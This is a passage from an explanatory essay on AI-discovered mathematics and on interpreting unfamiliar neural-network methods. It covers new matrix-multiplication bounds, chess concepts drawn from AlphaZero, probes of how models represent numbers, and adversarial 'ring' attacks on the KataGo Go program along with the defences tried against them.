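Using fewer multiplications may not make an algorithm faster. The Lille catalogue lists a version of the 48-multiplication scheme that needs about 7.4 × n^2.792 operations, including additions, for large n × n matrices. A version of Strassen's scheme with 15 additions needs about 6 × n^2.807. By these formulas, the 48-multiplication scheme needs fewer operations than Strassen's only for matrices with more than about a million rows.

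### Was it the first improvement in 56 years?

Google DeepMind presented the scheme as an improvement on Strassen's 1969 algorithm, and popular accounts turned this into the first improvement in 56 years. But people had multiplied 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications long before. cp4space described such a method in 2022, crediting it to Shmuel Winograd. It relies on the identity

x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂

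where the x's come from a row of A and the y's from a column of B. The left side has two multiplications and the right side has three. However, x₁x₂ depends only on the row and y₁y₂ only on the column, so you can compute each once and use it for a whole row or column of the result. For 4 × 4 matrices this takes 8 multiplications for the rows, 8 for the columns and 2 for each of the 16 entries, or 48 in all. A scheme that Abraham Waksman published in 1970 is usually credited with only 46, provided that one can also divide by 2.

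These methods assume that the entries commute, meaning that y₂x₂ equals x₂y₂. Numbers commute but matrices generally don't, so the identity fails when the entries are themselves matrices, and the saving cannot be repeated at every level. AlphaEvolve's scheme, like Strassen's, always keeps entries of A on the left and entries of B on the right, so it works recursively. It is the first known recursive scheme that multiplies 4 × 4 matrices of ordinary numbers with fewer than 49 multiplications, which is a narrower advance than the headlines suggested.

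It also did not set a record for large matrices. A table in *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* by Zadeh (2026) shows that schemes based on other sizes had brought the exponent below 2.780 by 1979. When Davis wrote, the best exponent was about 2.37, though the algorithms that achieve it are far too cumbersome to use.

Nobody has yet reported a scheme with 47 multiplications for ordinary numbers. The Lille catalogue still gave 48 as the best known number in November 2026, and *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, lists reaching 47 as an unsolved problem. Epoch AI thinks 48 is unlikely to be the minimum, and warns that more computing power alone might find a better scheme without giving anyone mathematical insight.

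### The exponent for large matrices

Mathematicians write ω for the lowest exponent that algorithms for multiplying n × n matrices can approach as n grows. It cannot be below 2, because the result has n² entries to compute. Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd lowered the known upper bound to 2.3755 in 1990, and by 2025 it had fallen only to 2.371339.

*Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, August 2026) lowered the upper bound on the exponent to 2.371177. Earlier mathematicians had reduced the search for better bounds to an optimisation problem in which any valid choice of parameters proves a bound. The team reformulated this problem so that a computer could handle nearly 7 million parameters instead of about 25,000. Their gradient-based program lowered the bound by about 0.000097. AlphaEvolve then rewrote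 parts of the program, which brought the total reduction to 0.000162. The team checked the final parameters in exact arithmetic, so the bound does not depend on trusting either program. They wrote that larger improvements would probably require new mathematical ideas.

Such an idea arrived in October, when OpenAI released a proof that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25. OpenAI credits its mathematical manuscripts to an unnamed internal AI model. In *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent*, Li (2026) traces the main idea to a difficulty in Strassen's later work. Suppose you want the sums x₀yᵢ + xᵢy₀ for i from 1 to q, which contain 2q products. For a very small number λ,

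(x₀ + λxᵢ)(y₀ + λyᵢ) = x₀y₀ + λ(x₀yᵢ + xᵢy₀) + λ²xᵢyᵢ

Subtracting x₀y₀ and dividing by λ gives the required sum plus an error of λxᵢyᵢ, which you can make as small as you like. This takes one multiplication for each i and one more for x₀y₀, or q + 1 in all. Standard results turn such approximate schemes into exact ones without raising the exponent.

If all 2q products could count towards one large matrix multiplication, choosing q = 3 would give ω < 2.322. But the index i behaves like a column number in one half of the sum and a row number in the other, so the halves don't fit together. For decades, mathematicians got around this by giving up part of the structure. OpenAI's proof shows that combining enough copies of the problem lets the halves fit together without giving up any structure, and the overhead does not affect the exponent.

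The bound of 9/4 comes from applying this idea to polynomials. Multiplying two polynomials with *a* coefficients each involves *a*² products of coefficients, but 2*a* − 1 multiplications are enough. You evaluate both polynomials at 2*a* − 1 points, multiply the values and use the results to find the coefficients of the product. Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, define a measure of how much matrix multiplication one can extract from such a task. For polynomials, the measure is at least *a*^(4/3) and at most (2*a* − 1)^(3/ω). Both bounds can hold as *a* grows only if 4/3 is no greater than 3/ω, so ω is at most 9/4.

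This solution is closest to the category described earlier as mathematics new to everyone, though its ingredients were old. Li describes the central step as an asymmetric version of a method that Strassen published in 1987. A survey of OpenAI's manuscripts, *What the Machine Invented* (2026), found no earlier work that combined the same ingredients.

People understood the proof well enough to rework it within weeks. OpenAI had proved the bound for complex numbers without constructing an algorithm. Doğan and colleagues extended it to every number system where you can add, subtract, multiply and divide, and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) gives an explicit algorithm. In *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026), Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam proved that no combination of the same ingredients can give a bound below 9/4.

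On 24 November OpenAI released another manuscript, claiming that ω is exactly 9/4, meaning that no method can do better. Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* reports that the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson was most surprised by the prospect of a proof that ω is greater than 2. *Tensor Degenerations for Matrix Multiplication* (2026) claims to prove that ω is 2, so at least one of the two claims is wrong. The upper bound of 9/4 does not depend on which claim is wrong.

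### Chess concepts from AlphaZero's activations

AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, learned chess entirely by playing against itself. Its network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search explores possible continuations. Players can copy its moves, but the reasons for them are in the network. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract some of these reasons and teach them to grandmasters in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023).

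They treated a concept as a direction in the network's activations. For a given position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with lines it had explored and rated lower. They then looked for a list of weights v such that, after each move,

v · (activations on the preferred line) ≥ v · (activations on the rejected line)

or the reverse, for concepts that AlphaZero's plan avoids. Among the lists that met this condition, they chose the one whose weights had the smallest total size, which leaves most weights at zero. They used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero of different strength disagreed about the best move, in order to find concepts that it had learned late in training.

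The researchers tested whether another network could learn the candidate concepts, and 97.6% of them failed. For each concept, they took an early version of AlphaZero, which seldom chose the same moves as the finished one, and trained it on positions that exemplified the concept. They then measured how often it chose the finished version's move in new positions, and compared this with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

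A filter for novelty removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates passed both filters. The researchers recorded the network's activations for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games, and broke each set of activations down into basic patterns. They kept a concept only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games reproduced it better than the patterns from human games did. This is indirect evidence of novelty, because both sets of patterns describe how AlphaZero's network responds to positions. A concept that strong players know but rarely get to use could still pass.

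In one puzzle, the grandmaster chose to develop White's bishop directly to e3. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, which provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn on h6, and then retreats to e3. The pawn's advance leaves Black's king more exposed. In one critical line, White can then come out ahead by giving up the queen for a knight and a bishop, a sacrifice that would lose without the pawn on h6. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that players already provoke pawn moves in this way, but suggest that the planned queen sacrifice is new. They suspect that AlphaZero finds such plans more easily because it never learned human rules of thumb such as getting the king to safety early.

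Four grandmasters took part. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's calculations for them, then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. With four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, each set contained 12 or 16 puzzles, so the percentages correspond to small numbers of answers:

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Reported gain in percentage points | Additional puzzles solved |
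|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 42 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 25 | 3 of 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 16 | 2 of 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6 | 1 of 16 |

The four grandmasters' combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24, and each of them improved. However, the experiment had no control group, such as grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's play in random positions, so the players may have learned what kind of move AlphaZero tends to play without learning the particular concepts. The new puzzles may also have been easier, since Schut and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty varied. But the scores may understate what the players learned, because in the final set they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then played something else. The study is stronger evidence that AlphaZero has plans top players overlook than that the teaching method works.

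### Results that arrive as proofs

A chess plan seldom comes with a proof, but some AI systems now write mathematical proofs in Lean, which checks every step. Readers do not have to trust the system that wrote the proof, but they still have to make sure that the statement Lean checked is the one they care about. *What the Machine Invented* lists the 9/4 upper bound among the results in OpenAI's October 2026 release that have a Lean proof. For the November claim that ω is exactly 9/4, the Lean proof covers only calculations without division, while the manuscript claims more, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică*. NDTV's *OpenAI Model Cracks Math Problem That Stumped Scientists For 57 Years* reports that OpenAI describes its manuscripts as "raw research data". Even a fully checked proof may contain more than its readers notice. In the November manuscript,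 the computer scientists Or Zamir and Ryan Williams found an intermediate step that would by itself answer a question open since the early 1970s, about how many logic gates a circuit needs to detect duplicates in a list. OpenAI had not announced this result, which still awaits verification, and Zamir told reporters that it was unclear whether anyone there had noticed it, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*.

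## How to tell whether an interpretation of an unfamiliar method is right

Researchers analyzing a network usually look for structure they already know, such as waves, circles or a number line. They can miss a method by measuring the wrong thing, as happened with modular multiplication until Nguyen reordered the numbers. They can also mistake a familiar pattern for the network's method when the network doesn't use it. This is especially easy with language models, because periodic patterns in numbers turn up almost everywhere.

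### Waves without remainders

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined the vectors that language models store for numbers up to 999. A Fourier transform of these vectors showed spikes, frequencies much stronger than their neighbours, at periods of 2, 5 and 10. Every model they examined, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3 and including several that are not transformers, had these spikes. So did GloVe and FastText, two older systems that learn one vector per word from the words that appear near it. Even the counts of how often each number occurs in the training text, which involve no model, had the same spikes.

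It is tempting to conclude that all these systems sort numbers by their last digit. To check, the researchers trained linear probes to predict a number's remainder from its vector. They scored the probes with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for guessing:

kappa = 100 × (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

A score of 0 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect. The study compared the raw counts with three networks of a few hundred million weights, all trained on the same 10 billion tokens. Two of the networks carry a running memory. One is an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, and the other is Gated DeltaNet, a newer design.

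| Source of the numbers' vectors | Spikes at 2, 5 and 10 | Kappa, remainder by 2 | Kappa, remainder by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Yes | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet | Yes | 95 | 78 |
| LSTM | Yes, and stronger at 10 than the transformer's | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Raw counts of number tokens | Yes | Near 0 | Near 0 |

A kappa of 85 means that the probe correctly identified the last digit of about 87% of the numbers. Its accuracy was no better than chance when it was applied to the LSTM.

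Fu and colleagues prove a theorem that explains how this can happen. A spike at period 5 depends on how far apart the averages of the five remainder groups are, but not on how widely the numbers scatter within each group. Suppose a network stores each number from 0 to 24 as a single value:

value = remainder after dividing by 5 + B × number of complete fives

The number 17 has a remainder of 2 and contains three complete fives, so if B is 0.1, the value for 17 is 2.3. Numbers with remainder 0 then lie between 0 and 0.4, those with remainder 1 between 1 and 1.4, and so on. Four cuts therefore separate the groups perfectly.

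If B is 10, the value of 17 is 32, and the values in order start 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 10, 11, 12. The remainders now cycle along the whole line. A linear probe can only divide the line into five stretches, one for each answer, so it gets at most 9 of the 25 numbers right, compared with 5 for guessing. But changing B shifts the average value for each remainder by the same amount, so the five averages stay 1 apart and the spike is as strong as before.

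The theorem also includes the converse claim that no linear probe can beat chance without a spike. The proof supports this only for probes that rely on differences between averages. Suppose the values are −1, −1 and 2 for three even numbers and 0 for each of three odd numbers. Both groups average 0, so there is no spike at period 2. A probe that labels values below −0.5 as even and the rest as odd still gets five of the six right.

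Large variation within the groups obscured the periodic signal in the LSTM. Adding residual connections, which let each layer add its result to a running vector as in a transformer, raised kappa to 85 for remainders after division by 2 and to 39 for remainders after division by 10.

Fu and colleagues include Nanda and colleagues in their criticism of work that inferred modular structure from a Fourier spectrum. This only slightly weakens the case for the clock algorithm, because Nanda and colleagues also removed the key frequencies and replaced the logits with a formula. The criticism is more serious for any claim about a language model that rests on the spectrum alone. A high kappa isn't enough to establish such a claim either. Beckmann and Queloz describe a stricter standard from recent philosophical work, on which a feature represents something only if it helps cause the relevant behaviour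 and the network uses it in a way that explains the network's success. By that standard, readable remainders are a good reason to run a replacement experiment.

### A pattern inherited from decimal writing

To find the source of the spikes, Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the training text with one drawn at random according to how often each number appeared overall. A transformer trained on this text had nearly the same spikes, but the remainders could not be read from it. The frequencies of numbers in text are therefore enough to produce the spikes. People presumably write round numbers such as 50 and 200 more often than 49 or 203, which would give the frequencies a pattern that repeats every 5 and 10 numbers.

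How well remainders can be read depends on how the numbers appear in context. When the researchers replaced the numbers in each text with a run of numbers from other texts, kappa for remainders by 10 fell from 85 to 29. When they kept the text unchanged but stopped the model from relating any two numbers to each other, kappa fell to 45.

Fu and colleagues also trained transformers to add six-digit numbers written in different bases. With base 10, remainders by 2, 5 and 10 became readable. With base 15, remainders by 3, 5 and 15 did. With base 16, none did. They explain this with the Chinese Remainder Theorem, since 10 and 15 are products of two different primes and 16 is not. The single failure, in base 16, is weak evidence for that explanation, especially since 16 is still divisible by 2, 4 and 8. But the change from base 10 to base 15 is strong evidence that the periods come from the notation.

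So the circles in GPT-J with periods of 2, 5 and 10 are less alien than they look, because they fit the human choice to write numbers in base ten, even though the model's designers didn't put them there. Decimal notation doesn't explain everything, since DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, reached a kappa of 84 for remainders after division by 7 and 92 for remainders after division by 9. Remainders after division by 7 were unreadable in all the smaller models tested.

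### Probes for the wrong quantity

Gurnee and colleagues, who explained how Claude breaks lines of text, report that they made little progress at first, when they used probes and activation replacement without looking at the model's features. In hindsight, they had trained probes for quantities that Claude does not represent cleanly, such as a mixture of the current position and the line width. They got further with features that a second network had found without any instructions about what to look for. These features showed that the model tracks the position and the width separately.

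A successful probe can still mislead researchers about how a model stores a quantity. Claude represents the number of characters in a line along a curve through six dimensions. A weighted sum can recover the count from that curve, so a linear probe explained 98.5% of the variance. A researcher who stopped there could have concluded that Claude stores the count along a straight line, and would have had no reason to look for the rotation that compares the count with the line width.

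Features complicate the interpretation by breaking a single curve into ten overlapping pieces, a drawback Gurnee and colleagues call a "complexity tax." They avoided some of it by describing the curve directly, but that takes a lot of researchers' time and works best for quantities people already know how to measure.

A probe's results also depend on its form and on the text used to train it. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, built probes on the assumption that models represent numbers as sine waves. In most cases, these probes identified numbers from the inner layers of six language models more than 90% of the time, including numbers absent from the probes' training data. Probes trained on ordinary prose also worked on arithmetic prompts, but probes trained on arithmetic prompts did not carry over to prose. This is a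 reason to be cautious about the many studies that examine only bare sums such as "36+59=".

Štefánik and colleagues also found that eight models agreed perfectly on the 63 strongest frequencies. Given the work of Fu and colleagues, this agreement is weak evidence of a shared method, because it could result from how often different numbers appear in text. Accurate readings of unseen numbers are better evidence that the models organise numbers systematically.

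### Prediction, removal and replacement

An interpretation should at least predict what the network does on inputs that weren't used to form it. Predicting the network's mistakes is more convincing than predicting its right answers, because any correct method would give the same right answers. The pizza interpretation and the account of line breaking both passed this test.

Ablation is more demanding because the researcher has to say which parts of the network matter. The result can depend heavily on what replaces the removed activity. The researcher can set it to zero or resample it, which means using its value on some other input. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports an experiment in which these two options gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons. A survey by Miller and colleagues, cited in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), also found that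 scores for how well a circuit accounts for a model's behaviour change a lot with seemingly minor choices. A result is much more reliable if it holds under more than one kind of ablation.

Replacing a component with a formula is an even harder test. The researcher has to specify what the component computes on every input, and any error in the formula can spoil the output. The clock formula passed this test, but a good average can hide rare inputs on which a formula fails. A researcher can check for such failures across all 12,769 sums, but nobody can check every possible text for a language model.

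### Proofs of accuracy

A proof can cover every input without running the network on each one. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used interpretations to prove a minimum accuracy for a network. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP layer, to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The transformers' average accuracy was 99.92%.

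The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number 1 smaller. If the input is 40, 39, 39, 39, the 40 gets 3.4 parts of the attention and the three 39s get 3 parts between them, so the 40 gets about 53%. When the numbers are further apart, the largest gets nearly all of the attention.

One way to prove how accurate such a network is requires no understanding at all. You run it on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million of them, and count the mistakes. The interpretation makes shorter proofs possible:

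| Proof | What it uses | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | Nothing | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check simpler inputs | The separate paths through the network | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Avoid checking most combinations | The whole interpretation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The proof with 34 million operations checks the network only on certain simpler inputs, which contain at most three different numbers. This is enough because a network that is right on those inputs must also be right on the full input built from them.

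The shortest proof guarantees much less because it has to assume the worst about everything the interpretation leaves out. An ordinary ablation replaces the unexplained activity with zero or a typical value, but a proof has to use whatever value would do the most harm. In these networks, one pattern in the attention scores is about 620 times as strong as the next. Yet simplifying each matrix behind that pattern separately made the worst-case error orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which left the guarantee useless. The small errors don't reinforce each other in practice, but nobody has a short argument for why they can't.

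The guaranteed accuracy can also be used to grade the interpretation. A wrong interpretation still gives a valid proof, but the guarantee will be poor. Comparing proofs of the same kind, Gross and colleagues found higher guarantees for networks whose attention was closer to the single pattern. The length of the proof also matters, because running the network on every input gives the best guarantee without any interpretation.

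*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to judge mechanistic explanations, regardless of how researchers found them, and lists further work by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues. The method is hard to scale. If worst-case errors already accumulate in a network with one attention head, they should be far worse in a language model with dozens of layers. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might settle for guarantees about typical cases.

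### When several explanations pass

Passing a test does not make an interpretation the only one that could pass. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, showed this with a network that computes "exclusive or". There are many ways to build this function from simpler logical steps, including

(a or b) and not (a and b)

(a and not b) or (b and not a)

The two formulas always give the same answer but use different intermediate values. A network that computes "a or b" as one of those values seems to be using the first formula.

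Researchers exhaustively checked a small network with two hidden layers of three neurons and found 85 different circuits that could each compute "exclusive or" perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates. The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that could hold their intermediate values. They tested whether changing those neurons had the same effect as changing the corresponding step of the algorithm. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with 159 possible placements between them.

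As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Selecting for simplicity still left more than one interpretation.

"Exclusive or" may have so many valid explanations partly because it is so simple. It has only four possible inputs, so each neuron takes about four distinct values, and many explanations can fit so few values. A formula for modular addition can be tested on 12,769 inputs, which makes an error easier to catch. Some of the team's results support this view, since networks that had to compute several logical functions at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four functions. However, a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

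Researchers have since looked for the same problem in language models, with mixed results. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that circuits for the same task in Pythia models differed when the inputs changed, but the circuits were interchangeable, so the differences did not reflect different mechanisms. *Explanation Multiplicity* varied the analysis within defensible limits and found circuits that were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of models. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. It seems that only some of the ambiguity is harmless, and that the only way to tell is to test whether one circuit can replace another.

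Méloux and colleagues consider several replies to their own objection. One is that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. Physicists, for example, have two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe different underlying quantities but predict the same results. Another reply, for those who want a single explanation, is to require more of it, such as an account of the parts of the network it leaves out. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) also calls for stricter limits on how researchers match parts of a system to steps of an algorithm, especially if the explanation is meant to predict behaviour they have not yet observed. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that causal abstraction, the usual criterion, is all-or-nothing,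 which makes it awkward to apply to a partial explanation such as a formula that accounts for 95% of the variance.

It is reasonable to judge an explanation by its usefulness as long as rival explanations agree about the cases people care about. A researcher with two explanations can look for an input or an intervention on which they disagree. For the clock and pizza explanations of modular addition, one such intervention is restricting the network to a single circle. If a thorough search finds no disagreement, the choice between the explanations matters little, at least until someone uses the network on a new kind of input.

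### Clearer, stranger or tangled

How well these tests work on stronger models will depend on what concepts those models contain. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2019) reported a conjecture by Olah, an interpretability researcher then at OpenAI. Olah conjectured that networks develop crisp concepts that people can understand as they approach and somewhat exceed human ability, and that their concepts become increasingly alien beyond that point.

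Olah confirmed in the comments that the post described his views accurately. When a reader asked about AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go far better than any person, he said he could only speculate, but that it must have abstractions human players lack. He expected alien abstractions to take more and more effort to understand, without a sudden barrier, and to be extremely useful to anyone who absorbed them. The chess concepts from AlphaZero fit this fairly well, since grandmasters had overlooked them but seemed able to learn something from them.

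Daniel Filan, who later reviewed Hubinger's post, thought the evidence was weak. It came from image networks, where stronger networks seemed to have more human-like concepts, but nobody had shown in enough detail how the networks construct those concepts. Images designed to activate a single neuron as strongly as possible can be unrecognizable. He added that a concept can be easy to understand and still be hard to find. People easily understand each other's concepts, but neuroscientists can't identify them from the brain's wiring. Go players had learned a lot from Go programs' moves, but Filan knew of no new Go knowledge that came from looking inside the programs.

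Linsley and colleagues found that image networks got better and then worse at predicting the activity of monkey neurons. This looks like the pattern Olah described, though a network that resembles a brain isn't necessarily easy to understand.

Kumar and colleagues doubt that there are tidy concepts to find. They hypothesize that ordinary training produces fractured and entangled representations. In a fractured representation, a single idea, such as how to add numbers, is split into separate pieces that operate in different contexts. In an entangled one, ideas that should be independent interfere with each other. For example, neurons that change the hair colour in a generated picture might also change the leaves in the background. Kumar and colleagues compare such a network to spaghetti code, a program full of special cases and copied fragments. If they are right, a model could keep improving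 without ever forming clear concepts.

The evidence comes from two networks that draw the same skull. Varying individual weights changed the picture in far more meaningful ways in the evolved network, while in the conventionally trained one it tended to break the picture's regularities. The researchers claim only that this result is likely when gradient descent trains a network towards a single fixed goal, not that it happens in all training by gradient descent. A language model is also very different from a network that draws one picture, because it processes the same idea in countless contexts. That variety might push the model to reuse one mechanism, or it might lead the model to build more separate ones.

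Addition, their example of an idea that might fracture, is only partly fractured in the language models studied so far. Llama-3.1-8B and Claude each reuse the same parts for sums in quite different contexts, but many of the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues examined follow narrow rules. A single method can therefore combine orderly, shared parts with a patchwork of narrow rules.

### The cases nobody solved

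Nobody knows how common tidy methods are, because researchers are more likely to explain a network that uses one. Suppose that 10 of 100 networks use tidy methods and 90 use tangled ones, and that researchers explain 9 of the tidy methods but only 3 of the tangled ones. Three quarters of the published explanations would then describe tidy methods, although only a tenth of the networks use them.

Researchers also choose tasks that they expect to be able to explain. Modular addition has an exact mathematical structure, and taking the largest of four numbers is very simple. Gross and colleagues found that all 151 of their networks worked in much the same way, so they did not select one that was unusually easy to explain. But the choice of task could still bias the results. Line breaking is a more natural task, since language models learn it from ordinary text. Gurnee and colleagues were still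 struck by how crisp the circuits were, and suggest that this may be because the model is so good at the task.

Fu and colleagues trained transformers on ordinary addition with sums up to 999, giving every number its own token. The strongest frequencies varied with the random starting weights and the training procedure, and remainders stayed almost unreadable. Even so, one network began to get unseen sums right late in training. Fu and colleagues do not explain how. The network may use waves at other frequencies, or something that nobody has thought to look for.

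To get a fairer estimate, researchers would need to choose a set of tasks and networks in advance, set a standard for success, and publish the failures along with the solutions.

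## When an unfamiliar method can be trusted

People already rely on many networks whose methods nobody has explained, and they mostly judge these networks by test results. The argument that they should not goes as follows:

1. Tests only sample a network's behaviour.
2. Several methods can pass the same tests.
3. Those methods can give different answers on inputs outside the tests.
4. People predict where a system will fail by imagining how a person would do the task.
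5. Their predictions therefore go wrong when the network's method is not a human one.

### What a test can miss

A test can cover every case only if there are few of them. Researchers can run a modular addition network on all 12,769 sums, but the board game Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so testing on a task like that gives only a statistical result. If a system makes no mistakes on n randomly chosen inputs, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. For example, 3,000 correct answers with no mistakes suggest an error rate below 1 in 1,000.

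Good test results justify trusting an unfamiliar method only if later inputs come from the same source as the tests. Suppose a Go program misjudges a kind of position that arises by chance in one game out of 10,000. A test of 1,000 random games would miss the flaw about 90% of the time, but an opponent who knew about it could try to set up the position in every game.

The clock and pizza algorithms show that different methods can pass the same test, but both are correct, so they agree on every input. Other networks have passed their tests with methods that fail elsewhere, including some in medical imaging. *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* (2026) recounts that networks for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays could exploit differences between the images that were unrelated to the disease, and that the accuracy of pneumonia detectors varied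 substantially between hospital systems. *ShortKit-ML* (2026) cites work in which the model of the scanner strongly predicted whether a scan was labelled "hip fracture". If a hospital used one scanner for emergencies and another for routine appointments, a network could score well there by recognising the scanner, then fail at a hospital with only one scanner.

### The Go program that overlooks rings

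Go players take turns placing stones on a grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to it are its liberties. A player captures an opponent's group by filling all its liberties. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself and combines a network with a search, as AlphaZero does. The number of "visits" per move measures how much it searches.

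Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. This attacker could ask KataGo's network what it would do in any position, but could not see its weights. The first version won by tricking KataGo, playing without search, into passing too early and ending the game. After the researchers added a rule against such passes, that attacker lost all 1,000 of its games, so they trained another. The new attacker used about 14% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo, and it also beat KataGo without the added rule:

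| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware.

The attacker plays Go badly enough to lose to amateurs. It builds a small group, lets KataGo enclose that group in a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring. KataGo does not detect the danger to the ring. It typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the whole ring.

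People can use the same trick. One member of the team, a Go expert, learned it from the attacker's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the strategy is simple enough for an amateur to copy. In ordinary play, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, needed a two-stone head start to beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), he said afterwards that he still couldn't be confident of beating it consistently with that head start.

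Go players had trained with KataGo and used it to analyse games since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the flaw before. They chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. This fits the claim that people misjudge where an unfamiliar method will fail, since no strong human player would overlook a ring like this. But people may also have missed the flaw because large rings are rare in ordinary games.

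### What causes the blind spot

Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations in two positions that were identical except for one stone that broke the ring. The activations were fairly similar up to layer 25, but at layer 26 a few groups of units responded very differently. Later training against the trick changed the same units. These results suggest where in the network to look for the error, but they don't show what the network computes there.

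KataGo's developer, David Wu, has proposed an explanation. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points on the board. The network may therefore count a group's liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. If the group is a chain or branches like a tree, adding the totals that arrive from different directions gives the right number. In a ring, a total can travel all the way round and include the same liberties twice, which makes the group look safer than it is. A more complicated count would avoid the error, but large rings are so rare in KataGo's games against itself that the network would have gained little in training from learning one.

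In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether convolution caused the blind spot. They trained a Go program built on a vision transformer, in which attention can carry information directly between distant points. It reached the level of top human players, but a new attacker still beat it in 78% of games with the same kind of trick. Even the original attacker, which had never trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of games when the program searched less. Convolution is therefore not necessary for the blind spot. The team suspects that self-play is the cause, since a program that only plays opponents as strong as itself may never explore such positions. However, a transformer could also learn to count liberties from stone to stone, so the experiment does not rule out double counting, and neither team traced such a count through a network.

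### How the later defences fared

Wu began adding ring positions to KataGo's training in December 2022. At first they made up 0.08% of its games against itself, and later a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but new ones succeeded. Tseng and colleagues also tried a stronger defence, in which KataGo and an attacker took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The table gives the results of attackers that trained against each defended program. One figure, the 27%, comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI:

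| Defended program | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo with ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo with ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same program with more search | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo with further positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, final attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
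| The same program and attacker | 4,096 | 4% |

All these attackers used rings, whose shapes differed in ways that people barely notice and can handle just as easily. An attacker with a different trick beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits. The attacker got KataGo to give away two stones where a rule against repeating earlier positions stopped it from recapturing, although KataGo's network receives a list of the moves that this rule forbids.

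A program can learn to beat any one attacker with little computing power, and each defence did increase the amount needed for the next attack. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the defenders. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually produce a program without such weaknesses.

The comparison with people is also not quite fair, because no grandmaster has had to play a vast number of games against an opponent who studies every reply, without being able to learn from any of the games. People might have exploitable blind spots too. But a novice can learn to defend against rings from a short explanation, whereas KataGo did not learn to do so reliably from a great many examples.

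### Race in medical scans

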